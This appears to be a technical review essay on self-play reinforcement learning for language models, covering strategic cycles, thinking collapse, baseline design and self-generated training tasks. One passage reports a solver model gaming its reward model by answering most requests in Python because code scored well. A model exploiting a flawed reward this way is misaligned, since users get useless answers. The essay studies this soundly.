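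The table below gives invented payoffs for three successive versions of a model, with one version per row. The payoff is the share of games won minus the share lost.

| | Against V1 | Against V2 | Against V3 | Average (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| V2 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| V3 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |

V2 wins 80 per cent of its games against V1, and V3 wins 80 per cent of its games against V2. If skill were all that mattered, as the Elo rating system used in chess assumes, V3 would win about 94 per cent of its games against V1. It wins 35 per cent. Splitting each payoff shows what happened:

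| Match | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 against V1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| V3 against V2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| V3 against V1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

Real progress here accounts for only a sixth of each version's margin over the last. Self-play relies on the assumption that beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this holds in transitive games and can fail in others.

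The split depends on which policies are compared. With only V1 and V2, the ratings would be −0.3 and +0.3, and the whole margin of 0.6 would count as skill. The whole margin counts as skill whenever only two policies are compared, so a match between a model and its predecessor can never reveal a cycle.

A cyclic part can also appear when there is no cycle. If V3 had won 94 per cent of its games against V1, the same arithmetic would still leave a cyclic part of about 0.1, because win rates can't exceed 100 per cent. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate removes this artefact.

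### Where cycles are most common

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that skill level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle because there are many styles of mediocre play but few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody.

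Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist. In their construction, each strategy uses its opening moves to signal an identity number. Once both players know who they are facing, they look up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and play so that this happens. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. The construction only requires a game in which players can finish exchanging numbers while either of them can still win. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play this way. The proof shows that a learner could cycle for a very long time, but it doesn't show that an ordinary learner would ever find these strategies.

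In the experiments, the researchers built about 1,000 agents for each game from two kinds of search program, with different strengths and random seeds, and included some agents that tried to lose. They sorted the agents into layers by finding the equilibrium mixture of the whole population, removing the agents it used, and repeating the process with the rest. A large layer means that many agents of similar strength counter one another. In all the real-world games they examined, the largest layers were in the middle of the sequence. This pattern depends partly on how the researchers chose the agents, and they say their method doesn't guarantee an even sample.

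Human data show a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) finds that non-transitivity is greatest at middling skill levels in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same pattern in games from two online chess servers, including when it counts rock-paper-scissors triples directly.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real-world game. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the strongest agent in almost all experiments. Training cycled at every population size in the disc game, while a population of one was enough to reach the strongest agent in a purely transitive game.

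If the account is right, the risk of cycling depends on where a model starts. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that imitation learning or built-in search lets training begin above the widest part. Pretraining on human text might do the same for a language model, but it seems to have helped little in SPIRAL. Before self-play, the model won fewer Kuhn Poker games against Gemini than a random player did. A model that starts so low would have to pass through the widest part as it improved.

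Whether cycles persist among the strongest players also depends on the game. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so cycles disappear at the top, but they may persist in games that require unpredictable play. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the layers kept growing with skill in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their resources among several areas. Balduzzi and colleagues list poker among the games in which cycles often arise.

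### How a model forgets a counter-strategy

A cycle can continue only if the model loses its ability to beat earlier strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who remembered how to beat rock would be ready when an opponent returned to it. But in plain self-play, a model learns only from games against its current opponent, so it can lose the skills it used against earlier ones.

Training sometimes removes a counter-strategy directly. In the Kuhn Poker cycle, calling with the queen is a defence against bluffs. Once the opponent stops bluffing, every such call loses an extra chip, so training makes calling less likely. In other games, the positions where the counter-strategy is needed may stop coming up. The model's play in those positions then no longer affects its reward, but updates from other positions can still change it because the same weights produce all the model's responses.

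Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with methods that train against mixtures of earlier agents, using Colonel Blotto with three areas and ten coins per player. The final agent from self-play did worst. But when they kept every agent self-play had produced and let the population mix its strategies, the population slightly outperformed two of the three alternatives. This suggests self-play had discovered useful strategies and then forgotten them. In a second game of the same kind, the full self-play population still came last, though by a smaller margin.

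In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained a small neural network to play simulated badminton, at first mainly against its most recent versions. Its improvement tended to level off at around three million steps, and Ding suggests that it may have overfitted to a narrow style. A second stage therefore used mostly older versions as opponents. Ding also played 30 saved versions from one run against each other, with 200 rallies per pairing. Some groups of versions did unexpectedly well or badly against others, which Ding describes as possible non-transitivity. Over 200 rallies, the win rate between two equally good versions will differ from 50 per cent by more than seven percentage points about one time in twenty, so isolated surprises among this many pairings mean little. A pattern shared by neighbouring versions is more convincing.

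### Have language models shown strategic cycles?

There is little direct evidence of strategic cycles in language models. A good test would be to save versions throughout a self-play run, play each version against every other, and look for later versions that lose to much earlier ones. The experiments with SPIRAL, MARSHAL and SCO-PAL described so far don't include this test.

The closest result is the SPIRAL model's nearly even score against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which is as consistent with a slow cycle as with slow progress. The model made large gains against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it probably did not return all the way to its starting point, but it could still have gone through smaller cycles.

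In the repeated hide-and-seek game, Xie and colleagues tested their GRPO-trained model at three points in training. Its average payoffs over 50 rounds, from 20 matches per entry, included these:

| Opponent and role | First checkpoint | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift, model as seeker | +29.6 | +34.8 | +38.3 |
| ToM1, a program that models its opponent, model as hider | +1.5 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
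| The same checkpoint, model as seeker | +11.1 | +18.3 | +2.9 |

The model got steadily better at exploiting the simple rule, while its results against ToM1 rose slightly and then fell. In the last row, the seeker's advantage over a hider with the same weights grew and then almost disappeared. Either the hider became harder to predict or the seeker became worse at predicting it. Playing the third checkpoint's seeker against the first checkpoint's hider, and the reverse, would help distinguish these explanations. The changes are not good evidence of a best-response cycle, because this was an offline run, not self-play. Xie and colleagues treat the differences between checkpoints as descriptive.

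### R-Diverse: returning to old questions

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed report of something like cycling in a language model. It studied R-Zero, a 2025 system in which one copy of a model, the Challenger, invents mathematics problems and another, the Solver, answers them. The two take turns training with GRPO, and in each round the Challenger trains for 5 steps and the Solver for 15.

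The Challenger is rewarded for questions that the Solver answers inconsistently. The Solver answers each question several times, and if $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the reward is $\min(s, 1-s)$, which peaks when half the answers agree. A question on which six out of ten answers agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing. The Challenger is also penalized when a question's wording resembles that of others in the same batch. This penalty doesn't cover earlier rounds, so the Challenger can reuse old questions without incurring it. The Solver then trains on the new questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct.

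Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's wording penalty fell during training while its questions became more repetitive in substance. To measure this, they had a coding model turn each question into a short Python program with generic variable names. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits produces nearly the same program as one about cars and their wheels. They then used a second model to convert the programs into vectors and calculated how similar the vectors were. They also had GPT-4o compare each new question with its three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds and judge whether it was a duplicate. R-Zero's share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 per cent over five rounds.

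The paper calls this "cross-iteration mode cycling", but the measurements can't show whether the Challenger leaves a type of question and later returns to it or never leaves it at all. Evidence for a cycle would be that questions in round 4 resemble those in round 1 more than those in round 3. Repetition within each round also rose, which fits a gradual narrowing at least as well as a cycle.

The 84 per cent figure should also be read with caution, because the judge was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they required the same core technique, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The store of old questions also grows every round, so a new question is more likely to have a close match even if the Challenger generates questions in the same way as before.

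R-Diverse, the system that Li and colleagues propose, gives the Challenger a memory. It stores usable questions from all earlier rounds and charges a new question for its similarity to them:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{max similarity} - 0.5\big]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{mean similarity} - 0.25\big]_+$$

Negative brackets count as zero. The first term discourages copies of individual old questions, and the second discourages topics the Challenger has already covered heavily. A question with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest match and an average similarity of 0.35 to the store receives a penalty of 0.25, half the maximum reward for difficulty. R-Diverse also uses the program-based similarity for the penalty within each batch, and fills about 30 per cent of the Solver's training data with old questions to reduce forgetting.

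With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59 to 53 per cent over five rounds, even though the store was growing. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| System | Before training | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |

R-Zero lost nearly all its gains. The drop was much smaller with Qwen3-8B-Base, from 54.7 to 53.1. R-Zero's overall average, which also includes three general reasoning tests, was slightly higher after five rounds (39.2) than after three (38.7). R-Diverse's score for the smaller model rose in every round, but the rise from round 3 to round 4 came entirely from the AIME 2025 competition, where the score jumped from 6.3 to 16.0. The average of the other six benchmarks fell by half a point.

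Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on the smaller model. The final score fell from 52.6 to 49.9 without the two memory penalties, and to 49.6 without the whole memory component, which includes the replay of old questions. Removing the program-based similarity but keeping the memory gave 50.5. If these runs also lasted five rounds, either part alone prevented most of R-Zero's decline. Memory helped, but repetition across rounds can't be the whole reason for the collapse, since the system still performed fairly well without any memory.

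The paper also includes a cross-version table, which is missing for games. Li and colleagues took 200 questions from R-Diverse's Challenger in each round, got reference answers from GPT-4o, and tested every version of the Solver on all the questions. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Questions from | Untrained | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Solver 4 | Solver 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
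| Round 1 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| Round 2 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Round 3 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Round 4 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Round 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 50.5 |

This looks like progress in skill. Later Solvers generally do better on every set, including the oldest, and later questions are generally harder for every Solver. The exceptions are at most 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 200 questions. The Solver sees old questions again during training, so we can't tell from the table whether it would have forgotten them without that repetition. The same table for R-Zero would be more informative, because a Solver that was forgetting should get worse on the early questions over training.

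Even a clear pattern of forgetting there would not be a strategic cycle. The Challenger and Solver don't play a zero-sum game, because the Challenger earns reward for the Solver's uncertainty, not for its wrong answers. When the Challenger returns to an old type of question, it does so because that type still earns reward, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player returns to rock because rock beats the latest opponent.

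## Why do some models stop reasoning or repeat one move during self-play?

While a model caught in a strategic cycle keeps changing its play, other models settle into one habit, such as always answering "bet", and stop writing out their reasoning before they move. The main evidence for this thinking collapse comes from an ablation of SPIRAL, in which Liu and colleagues removed the separate baseline for each player's role.

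### The collapse in SPIRAL

| | With role baselines | Without role baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Steady at 1,300 to 1,500 characters | From about 2,000 characters to almost none |
| General reasoning benchmarks | From 40 to 47 per cent | From 44 to 40 per cent |
| Size of the gradient | Steady at about 0.1 | Erratic spikes, then close to zero |

Without role baselines, the score on mathematics benchmarks also fell from 35 to 12 per cent. The drop on the general tests was much smaller, perhaps because those tests are multiple-choice and a model can often pick the right option without working it out. Asking the collapsed model to show its working would help reveal whether it can no longer reason or has just stopped doing so.

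The paper places the collapse at several different points in training. In one place the reasoning disappears within 100 steps, and in another the model stops reasoning after 200. The mathematics score crashes at around step 150, and the gradient shrinks toward zero after step 200. These could be stages of one gradual process, although Liu and colleagues also write that the mathematics score crashed precisely when the model stopped reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with reasoning disappearing within 100 steps.

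### What a role baseline does

SPIRAL's method, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a running average of the results for each game $G$ and role $p$, and subtracts it from each new result:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

SPIRAL sets $\alpha = 0.95$, which gives the last 14 games about half the weight in the average, so the baseline can adjust as a role's expected return changes during training.

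Suppose the first player wins 80 per cent of games and there are no draws. The first player's average return is then +0.6 and the second player's is −0.6. A single baseline for both roles would be exactly 0, as in any zero-sum game, which is the same as having no baseline. The advantages are:

| Result | Pooled baseline: first player | second player | Role baselines: first player | second player |
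|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins (80%) | +1 | −1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second player wins (20%) | −1 | +1 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

Role baselines make the advantage small for an expected win and large for an upset. Across both roles, the variance of the advantage falls from 1.0 to 0.64, which reduces gradient noise about as much as increasing the batch from 128 games to 200.

However, a constant baseline does not change the gradient on average. For any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the response,

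$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s)\; b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid s) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The pooled baseline therefore adds noise but no bias, and nothing in this example favours short answers over long ones.

The extra noise may also be small. At one of Kuhn Poker's equilibria, the first player wins 25 hands out of 54, so role baselines would reduce the variance by only about half a per cent. But the gap between roles could be much wider early in training. For instance, if an illegal move loses the game, the first player has the first chance to make one.

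### Why would noise end in short answers?

Liu and colleagues argue that high variance in the gradient drives the model towards degenerate solutions. As evidence, they point to the spikes in the gradient and its later disappearance. The disappearance does suggest that the model is stuck, because reinforcing a response whose probability is already close to 1 changes almost nothing. But it doesn't explain why the model got stuck on short answers in particular.

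Research on small decision problems suggests that a baseline's level affects learning apart from its effect on variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) finds that baselines that produce identical variance still lead to different results. When the baseline is too low, the learner commits to whatever actions it happens to sample and can end up always choosing a bad one. A baseline that is too high makes the learner less likely to repeat the actions it samples, so it keeps exploring. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyzes this idea mathematically and links a baseline's benefit to how much it limits aggressive updates toward sampled actions.

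The effect is easy to see when rewards carry no information. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, picks "bet" 90 per cent of the time, and earns +0.6 for either answer. The average gradient is zero, but about nine samples in ten move the model slightly towards "bet", while each of the others moves it back nine times as far. If the rarer answer happens not to come up for a while, "bet" becomes even more likely and the correction even rarer.

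With a pooled baseline, the stronger role in the example above is in this position, since its average advantage is +0.6. The weaker role's average is −0.6, which should have the opposite effect. Because the two roles share weights, it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. To test whether commitment or noise causes collapse, one could set every role baseline 0.3 too low in one run and 0.3 too high in another, since both errors add the same variance. If only the low baselines led to collapse, commitment would be a better explanation than noise.

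The weaker role might harm training in a different way. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that penalizing wrong answers can also lower the probability of right ones, or leave it almost unchanged. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a more severe version in models that use tools, where correct responses become steadily less likely, gradients grow and training collapses. In the example, the weaker role loses four games out of five. Each loss has an advantage of −1 with a pooled baseline, but only −0.4 with a role baseline. If the reasoning in lost games resembles the reasoning in won games, repeated penalties could make both less likely. Researchers could test this in SPIRAL by tracking the probability of well-reasoned winning responses during the ablation run.

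None of these explanations requires the reward to favour short answers, but they do assume that nothing in the reward keeps answers long. In a game, the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning behind a move. In Kuhn Poker, two copies of a model that always bets and always calls break even with each other on average, so self-play may do little to make the model start reasoning again.

Similar failures occur without self-play. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The model began to produce the same thought and move for different hands. Neither increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters nor doubling the training to 30,000 steps prevented this. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that normally trains a separate estimator to supply the baseline,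 so a crude baseline is unlikely to be the only cause of these failures.

Wei and colleagues attribute these failures to a reward that depends only on actions. They add a second model that corrects the agent's reasoning at every step, and train the agent to imitate the corrections. Using a model to give the reasoning a numerical score worked less well, since it raised the rewards but not the share of games solved.

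Two other papers report shorter outputs in single-agent training:

- *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) finds that a model writes empty reasoning sections when it gets no reward for their content.
- *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) finds that a model with half a billion parameters, trained on school mathematics, sometimes shrinks its answers to about ten tokens. In other runs it writes until it reaches the length limit.

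These cases make it more plausible that thinking collapsed in SPIRAL because noisy updates gradually reduced reasoning and the reward did nothing to preserve it. If so, the role baselines helped by making the updates less noisy. No experiment has yet separated the effects of the reward from those of the noise.

### How MARSHAL estimates advantages

MARSHAL also separates the roles, but it uses GRPO and has to deal with rewards that arrive during a game. Yuan and colleagues start from a version of GRPO for such rewards, which first centres and rescales every individual reward and then adds up the results from the current turn to the end. They reverse the order. If $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$, the advantage at turn $k$ is

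$$R_k = \sum_{j\ge k} r_j, \qquad A_k = R_k - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p)$$

where $\mathbf{R}^p$ contains the sums from every turn played in role $p$. They also drop the division by the standard deviation.

The order matters when games differ in length. Take one game of two turns and another of four, each earning a single point on its last turn. The average reward per turn is 1/3. Ignoring the rescaling, which doesn't affect the signs, the advantages of the opening moves are:

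| | Rewards | Centre, then sum | Sum, then centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short game | 0, 1 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Long game | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1/3 | 0 |

Both openings led to one point, yet the older order rewards the first and penalises the second. MARSHAL's order treats them equally.

MARSHAL still uses one average for all turns of a role. In a Hanabi game that earns a point on each of four turns, the rewards summed from each turn to the end of the game are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their average is 2.5, so the last correct play gets an advantage of −1.5. By the argument above, this adds noise rather than bias, and a separate average for each turn would remove it.

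MARSHAL's training objective also divides each game's contribution by its number of turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) shows that this kind of normalisation favours actions that lead to fewer turns when the final reward is the same. It links this bias to "lazy" agents, which return empty outputs or only summarise what others wrote. MARSHAL may therefore slightly favour short games, in addition to giving a bonus for short responses.

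### The MARSHAL ablation

Yuan and colleagues retrained each of their three specialists with one change removed at a time. They tested the models on six games, with separate scores for the two seats in the four competitive games, so each model has ten scores. The number of scores that fell was:

| Specialist | With one advantage for the whole game | With both roles in one group |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
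| Kuhn Poker | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mini Hanabi | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Scores dropped most when the poker specialist played Leduc Hold'em. On the paper's rescaled measure, it scored 63.9 moving first and 62.1 moving second. These scores fell to 32.3 and 31.2 without turn-level advantages, and to 35.7 and 21.5 without separate roles.

Removing a component also raised the score in 17 of the 60 comparisons. With both roles in one group, the tic-tac-toe specialist's score at tic-tac-toe rose from 75.3 to 82.7 when moving first and fell by less than a point when moving second. This is surprising because Yuan and colleagues use tic-tac-toe as their example of a game in which the two roles have different returns. Without turn-level advantages, the poker specialist's score at Kuhn Poker rose from 79.0 to 92.5 when moving first. That rise could easily be due to chance, because a standard error of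 0.03 chips is about 12 points on this scale. Some of the drops in score could also be due to chance.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that both changes are essential. Their results support using separate role averages for the poker specialist but not for the Hanabi specialist, which improved on six of its ten scores when separate averages were removed. They attribute the mild effect in Hanabi to the players' similar returns. This fits the theory, because if both roles have the same average return, the pooled average is also the same.

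None of the ablated models scored zero on any game, and Yuan and colleagues don't report a loss of reasoning in them. A shared baseline therefore doesn't always lead to thinking collapse. MARSHAL differs from SPIRAL in several ways that might have prevented collapse: it penalises drift from a reference model, starts from a model that already reasons at length, and trains for half as many steps.

### When pooling inflates the gradient

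Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cause further trouble when different agents share a group. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, study teams of language models that work together on mathematics and search. They show that pooling multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient by roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

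where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of the rewards on the turns when that agent acts, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are those of the whole group. Suppose one agent takes 90 per cent of the turns and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while another acts only on hard problems and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The factor is about 0.65 for the first agent and 4.1 for the second, so the rarely used agent gets very large updates.

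In the 80 per cent example from SPIRAL, the factor is (0.64 + 0.36)/1 = 1. The gap between the roles increases the pooled variance by just enough to cancel its own effect, as it does in any two-player zero-sum game where both players act equally often. This inflation therefore can't explain thinking collapse in such a game, although part of each update still reflects the role rather than the quality of play.

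Feng and colleagues compute a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent. This largely removed the gradient spikes and raised the average score by 5.6 points in mathematics and 15.2 in search. Their agents cooperate on tasks set from outside, so the result shows that separate statistics help specialised agents but doesn't test self-play.

### Groups in which every reward is equal

As a group with equal rewards provides no training signal, GRPO learns nothing from games that all end the same way. For a group of $G$ games with win probability $p$ and no draws, the chance of this is

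$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight games per group, the chance that the same side wins all of them is 0.8 per cent when the players are evenly matched, but 66 per cent when one side wins 95 per cent of the time. A group in which every game is a draw also gives no learning signal. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so they learn nothing further from playing each other.

When all the responses in a group get the same game result, even a small bonus can determine their advantages. If four responses all win and earn bonuses for brevity of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, standard GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Bonuses a hundred times smaller would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Training on this group therefore pushes the model toward brevity as strongly as training on another group might push it toward winning. MARSHAL avoids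 this amplification by not dividing by the standard deviation, but its length bonus still affects groups with equal game results.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes another consequence, which is that when a prompt's rewards vary little, training mostly follows the penalties for drifting from a reference model and the bonuses for randomness. The paper proves that the size of a prompt's task gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. The gradients from the penalties and bonuses don't shrink in this way. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from these other terms stayed flat.

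They argue that this leads to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning varies from sample to sample but is much the same for different problems. The argument is easier to follow for the randomness bonus than for the penalty. A reference model's reasoning depends on the problem, so it is unclear why staying close to it should make the trained model reason the same way about different problems.

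To fix this, they rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and train only on the top ones, keeping enough to cover a chosen share of the total variance. This improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming, which supports the view that uninformative prompts do harm, whatever the exact mechanism. The proposed mechanism, as it stands, can't explain thinking collapse in SPIRAL, because SPIRAL has no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

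Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't explain every collapse either. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO training often collapsed abruptly when Qwen3 was learning to shop on a simulated website, and that removing the division didn't help. *RAGEN* (2025) finds that agents at first improved on simple tasks, then began reusing the same reasoning with little variation, a pattern it calls the "Echo Trap". *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that variety also shrinks when a model sets its own tasks.

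### A player with no choices left

In SPIRAL, the model repeated one move even though it could still have chosen another. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) studied what happens when the rules take a player's choices away. Its learners were tables of numbers and small neural networks, not language models.

In the main experiment, an agent learned Kuhn Poker by playing both seats for 20,000 games, and Kujur repeated the run 20 times. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and usually picks the best. Halfway through, the first player lost some or all of its betting actions. Kujur measured what remained by counting the situations with at least two legal actions, weighted by how often play reaches them. The first player's average result after the change, in chips per game, was:

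| First player's options | Learning in self-play | Equilibrium players that don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.034 | −0.053 |
| Can't open with a bet, but can call or fold | −0.065 | −0.053 |
| Must check, then fold to any bet | −0.926 | −0.221 |

With no choices left, the first player lost almost one chip per game, the most it could lose in that position. The opponent learned within about four games to bet every time. Restoring the missing actions reversed the damage just as quickly.

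Kujur used two controls, with five runs each, to test whether continued learning was responsible. The loss was 0.141 chips when the agent stopped learning at the moment of the change, and 0.228 chips when the constrained player faced a fixed equilibrium opponent. Kujur concludes that co-adaptation drives the collapse, but only one player could adapt. The controls show that the heavy loss requires an opponent that learns to exploit the constraint.

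The size of each loss follows closely from the rules of the game. A player who must check and fold loses one chip whenever the opponent bets. If the opponent passes, the higher card wins one chip. The learning agent picked a random action 15 per cent of the time, so even after learning to bet, it passed in 7.5 per cent of games, whatever card it held. The first player breaks even on average in those games, so the expected loss is 0.925 chips per game. An equilibrium opponent bets with every king and a third of its jacks, or in 4/9 of games. It passes with a jack in 2/9 of games, and the first player wins a chip. When it passes with a queen, the first player breaks even on average. The expected loss is therefore 2/9, or 0.222. The experiment confirms that Q-learning finds the best response quickly.

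Kujur also claims that a single remaining decision is enough to prevent collapse. Kuhn Poker is a special case because in one of its equilibria the first player never opens with a bet, so a perfect player does just as well without that option. In another game, the one remaining decision might matter much less. Kujur's theory guarantees only a benefit proportional to how often play reaches the decision and how much the decision is worth.

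The result varied more across learning methods than the paper suggests. A small neural network lost 0.994 chips per game, but REINFORCE and PPO lost exactly 0.500. Kujur attributes this partial protection to how these methods represent probabilities. However, a check-and-fold player would also lose 0.500 to an opponent that bets at random, so the opponent may have learned very little. In a cooperative matching game, limiting one player to a single action reduced the score only from 1.57 to 1.44, since the partner had no reason to exploit the limit.

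Training against a population of different policies reduced the loss but didn't remove it:

| Number of policies in the population | First player's average result |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play | −0.927 |
| 3 | −0.275 |
| 5 | −0.418 |
| 15 | −0.598 |

The text describes steady improvement as the population grows, but these numbers get worse, possibly because PSRO builds its population by adding best responses, so a larger population may include more opponents that exploit the forced player well. The figure for five policies comes from only three runs, and the trend needs to be replicated before it is good evidence about the effect of population size.

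Kujur is the sole author, and the networks have only two layers of 64 units. The comparison with language models is also limited because a player forced to fold by the rules can't recover by learning, while a model that always answers "bet" could recover if it sometimes tried another move and earned more. But training can reinforce a better move only if the model samples it, and after a thinking collapse it may almost never do so.

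## What goes wrong when a model sets the tasks it is trained on?

The rules of Kuhn Poker determine which situations a model can meet and who wins. In asymmetric self-play, the model influences both because it proposes tasks as well as solving them, often using the same weights with a different prompt for each role. The solver earns reward for good answers. The proposer earns reward for tasks that the solver fails, or for tasks it solves about half the time, so the tasks should get harder as the solver improves. But the solver can also fail a task because the task makes no sense or its answer key is wrong.

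### Which tasks earn the most?

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a typical reward, the one for inconsistent answers described earlier. On their scale, if $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one, which also serves as the answer key, the proposer earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetitive wording. The solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers match. Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a theoretical result: the distance between the solver and an optimal policy is at least proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is largest at one half. That argument assumes that the reward tracks correctness. In R-Zero, $\hat p$ measures agreement, and a solver can disagree with itself for many reasons.

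The invented questions below show what this reward favours, compared with simply paying the proposer for the share of wrong answers.

| Question | The solver's ten answers | Pay for wrong answers | Pay under R-Zero | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 10 right | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hard but fair problem | 6 right, 4 different mistakes | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes, with the right answer |
| Problem with a tempting mistake | 4 right, 6 with the same mistake | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes, with the wrong answer |
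| Question with two readings | 5 for each reading | 0.5, if the key accepts one reading | 1 | Yes, with an arbitrary answer |
| Question with no answer | 10 different guesses | 1 | 0.2 | No |

If the proposer is rewarded when the solver answers incorrectly, its best strategy is to write unanswerable questions. R-Zero's reward mostly avoids this, but it is highest for ambiguous questions, and it gives the proposer no reason to choose a fair problem over one that tempts the solver into a mistake.

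Training can reinforce the tempting mistake. Suppose the solver answers that problem five times in training, making the mistake three times and getting it right twice. The majority vote treats the mistake as correct, so GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.82 and each right answer −1.22. The mistake becomes more likely, the solver's answers agree more often, and a later vote is even less likely to select the right answer.

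### Paying the proposer for failure

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used the simpler kind of reward. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote instructions as the proposer and answered each one several times as the solver. A separate reward model, trained on preferences, scored the answers. The solver earned that score and the proposer earned the negative of the average score, so the game was zero-sum. A penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged the proposer from writing meaningless strings.

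In some experiments, play still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". The solver often answered most requests in Python, even when code was useless, because the reward model scored it well. In principle, the proposer should stop this by writing requests for which Python scores badly, but there are few such requests if the reward model overrates code on almost every request.

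To remedy this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate the quality of each exchange from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion it meets, such as a clear instruction or a response that answers it. Both roles receive this rating on top of their other rewards, so both gain from a sensible exchange and the game is no longer zero-sum. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

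They measured the effect on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4o judging each trained model against the original. Ties count separately, so the original model would win about a third of the time against itself.

| Starting point | GRPO on human-made instructions | Self-play without quality rating | Self-play with quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.9% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
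| Model already trained with GRPO | 40.9% (no further training) | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The half-point difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The difference in the second row is more suggestive. Much of it comes from Vicuna, a subset of open-ended conversational prompts, where the win rate rose from 28.7 to 36.3 per cent without the rating and to 46.3 per cent with it. These percentages are consistent with a set of 80 prompts, so the larger rise would be 14 prompts. Self-play with the rating also made the model worse on Koala, a subset of typical chatbot queries.

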